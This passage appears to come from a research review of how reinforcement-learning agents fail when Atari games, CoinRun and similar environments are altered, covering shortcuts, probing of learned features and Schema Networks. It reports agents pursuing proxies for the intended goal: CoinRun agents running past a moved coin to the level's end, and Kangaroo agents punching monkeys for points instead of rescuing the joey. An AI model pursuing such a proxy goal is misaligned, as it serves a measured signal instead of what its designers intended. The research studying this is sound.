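Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, in the new and old versions of the game. For lazy-opponent Pong, this gives −86 percent for DQN and +55 percent for people. But the people started near the bottom of the scale, and after the change they were only about three points ahead of DQN. Their improvement was also within the margin of error. They always played the variant last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not. Their scores are good evidence that the lazy opponent is no harder to play against, but weak evidence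 of how well people adapt.

Agents can also rank differently under two similar changes. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road. When all the cars stopped, PPO's average fell from 31 crossings to 8, and the average for M-DQN, a variant of DQN, fell from 34 to almost zero. IMPALA still made 35. In another version of the game, the cars stopped at the edge. M-DQN then made 40 crossings and PPO 39, but IMPALA made only 11. A researcher who tried only one of these versions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which agents can cross a road without traffic.

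Results for the same algorithm can differ between studies too. When HackAtari turned all the bricks in Breakout red, DQN's average score went from 123 to 144, a difference within the margin of error. But the performance of Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents had collapsed after a change of brick colour. The agents differed in their training, and the new colours may also have differed, so sensitivity to brick colour is not a fixed property of DQN.

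A collapse does not always mean that the agent was using a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues had noticed that punching the monkeys that attack her earns more points than rescuing the joey. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, which is a good policy for the reward they are trained on. The variant removes the monkeys, so the agents lose their source of points and have not learned another.

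Agents that receive objects instead of full pictures coped better. Colour changes hardly affected them. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30 percent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. However, most changes to how a game works still caused large drops in performance for all the object-based agents.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

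Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition requires a low reward in the altered environment and behaviour that looks directed at some goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's path through the level. The left side is the probability of that path under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. A smooth run to the end of a level meets the condition because "get to the end" explains it well, but jittering on the spot does not meet it.

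A policy that can't see the coin still picks it up when it happens to be on the way. The agents missed the coin less often than such a policy would, but their advantage may be small and have nothing to do with the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

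A little variety in training is enough to change the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents learned to pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could also find them anywhere else. If the coin is always at the end, an agent that can locate the end can discard the coin's position without losing reward, like the third bit in the three-bit task, but it loses reward by ignoring the coin once the coin is sometimes elsewhere.

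Other shortcuts last longer. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, they still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys were plentiful, the agents still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

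A changed game can reveal which cue an agent uses even when neither option is a mistake. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89 percent of the time, which shows that they mainly used colour, although training had never separated colour from shape and so gave them no reason to prefer either.

Agents that control a body can also have overlapping cues. Beylier and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated, muscle-driven human arm and press whichever of four buttons a screen indicated. The buttons never moved, so an agent could learn the right joint positions for each button without looking at the button. The agents relied more on signals from the arm than on vision. New agents trained with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres paid more attention to the buttons but performed far worse. Beylier and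 colleagues think the first agents may have overfitted to the fixed positions. They did not test those agents with moved buttons, which would have shown whether relying on the arm's signals was harmful.

### Missing information or disrupted features

An agent that fails after the game is changed may never have encoded the variable it needed. For example, a Pong agent's features might contain the opponent's vertical position but no other information about where the ball is. Alternatively, the features might have contained the ball's vertical position in ordinary play until the altered picture disrupted them.

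Changing the game can disrupt an agent simply by shifting a feature's value. Suppose one feature equals the ball's height plus 50, where the 50 comes from the brightness of a wall, and the next layer subtracts 50 to position the paddle. If a new wall colour turns the 50 into 80, the paddle will be 30 pixels off, even though the feature still tracks the ball just as closely. A probe trained on ordinary frames will also be 30 pixels off, but a new probe trained on the altered frames will recover the height perfectly. If the new probe also failed, the information might be missing.

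*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan et al., 2022) did part of this test by training linear probes on the last layer of Pong agents to predict where the ball would arrive on the agent's side. The probe explained 41 percent of the variance for a standard DQN agent, and 55 and 57 percent for two agents that had trained against earlier versions of themselves. These two agents beat the standard one by about 20 points.

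The standard agent's features therefore held some information about the ball, but it could have come from the opponent's paddle. With a correlation of 0.996, the paddle's height explains 99 percent of the variance in the ball's current height. A probe that picks up only the paddle would give almost the same results as one that picks up the ball. Telling them apart would require probing frames in which the two heights differ, such as those from games against the lazy opponent. He and colleagues did not report such a test.

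The likelihood of disruption also depends on the kind of change. Hiding the opponent produces pictures unlike any in training, so disruption is a serious possibility. It is less likely with a lazy opponent, because every object looks normal and only the combination of positions is unusual. DQN and PPO failed against the lazy opponent too. In the Breakout study, the ball and paddle looked the same after the brick colour changed, so the agents that failed may well have had the information they needed but been unable to use it.

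Agents with different kinds of input provide the clearest evidence. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on six kinds of input. Four of these were simplified pictures that showed the objects without the background. The agents all scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong:

| Input | Ordinary opponent | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
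|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects as drawn, no background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Three more simplified pictures | 21 | 8 to 12 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list received the ball's position as plain numbers, and the switch to a lazy opponent left that input intact. The agent still lost every point, most likely because its policy relied on the opponent instead of the ball's position.

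The agents with simplified pictures had also trained with the opponent in view, but they did not need it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues think this is because image networks combine information from nearby pixels first. With the background gone, the ball may be the easiest thing for such a network to use, because it is right next to the paddle when it bounces.

How an agent fails can also help distinguish a shortcut from disrupted features. An agent that relies on the opponent should keep its paddle level with the lazy opponent's, a mistake that disrupted features would not normally cause. The CoinRun agents made the mistake expected from a shortcut, and they avoided obstacles on the way, so moving the coin had not disrupted their features in general. Their behaviour doesn't show whether the features also contained the coin's position. Probing for it would help, and so would freezing the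 encoder and retraining only the output layer on levels with moved coins. If the agent then learned to fetch the coin, its features must already have contained the coin's position.

### Following a correlate of the state

A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle still tracks the ball indirectly. As long as the game doesn't change, an observer could work out the ball's height from the agent's features to within a few pixels, which counts as decodable by the usual standard. Greydanus and colleagues noticed a similar case in Ms. Pac-Man, where some partly trained agents seemed to track Pac-Man by the corridors it had cleared of dots. A shortcut agent is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that a competent agent's features carry information about the state.

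The agent's policy lacks part of the game's causal structure. The ball's height influences the opponent's paddle and also determines where the agent's paddle has to be. Freezing the opponent breaks only the first link. Richens and Everitt's robustness theorem is about what an agent must know to cope with changes of this general kind, so an agent that can't cope with them does not contradict it.

An agent that relies on a shortcut may be missing only a small part of how the game works. The CoinRun agents could deal with enemies and obstacles in new levels, so they had apparently learned a good deal about what causes what in the game. But their behaviour did not reflect that the reward comes from the coin rather than from the end of the level.

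In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) designed an agent to learn causal rules directly. Each rule predicts what will be true at the next step if certain conditions all hold. For example, a rule might predict that a ball moving down onto a paddle will bounce up. To choose actions, the Schema Network works backwards through these rules from a reward to the moves that would bring it about. It therefore contains a world model and has no separate policy to train.

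Kansky and colleagues trained the Schema Network on ordinary Breakout and then altered the game, for example by adding a wall in the middle or shifting the paddle. The objects were in new places but moved and earned points as before. The rules the network had learned still applied because they depend on objects' positions relative to each other, not their positions on the screen. The network played the new versions without further training. Kansky and colleagues report that it transferred better than both A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns no explicit rules, and an extension of A3C designed for transfer.

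The Schema Network also had the advantage of a separate vision system that gave it a list of objects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Pong agent that lost every point to the lazy opponent also had a list of objects.
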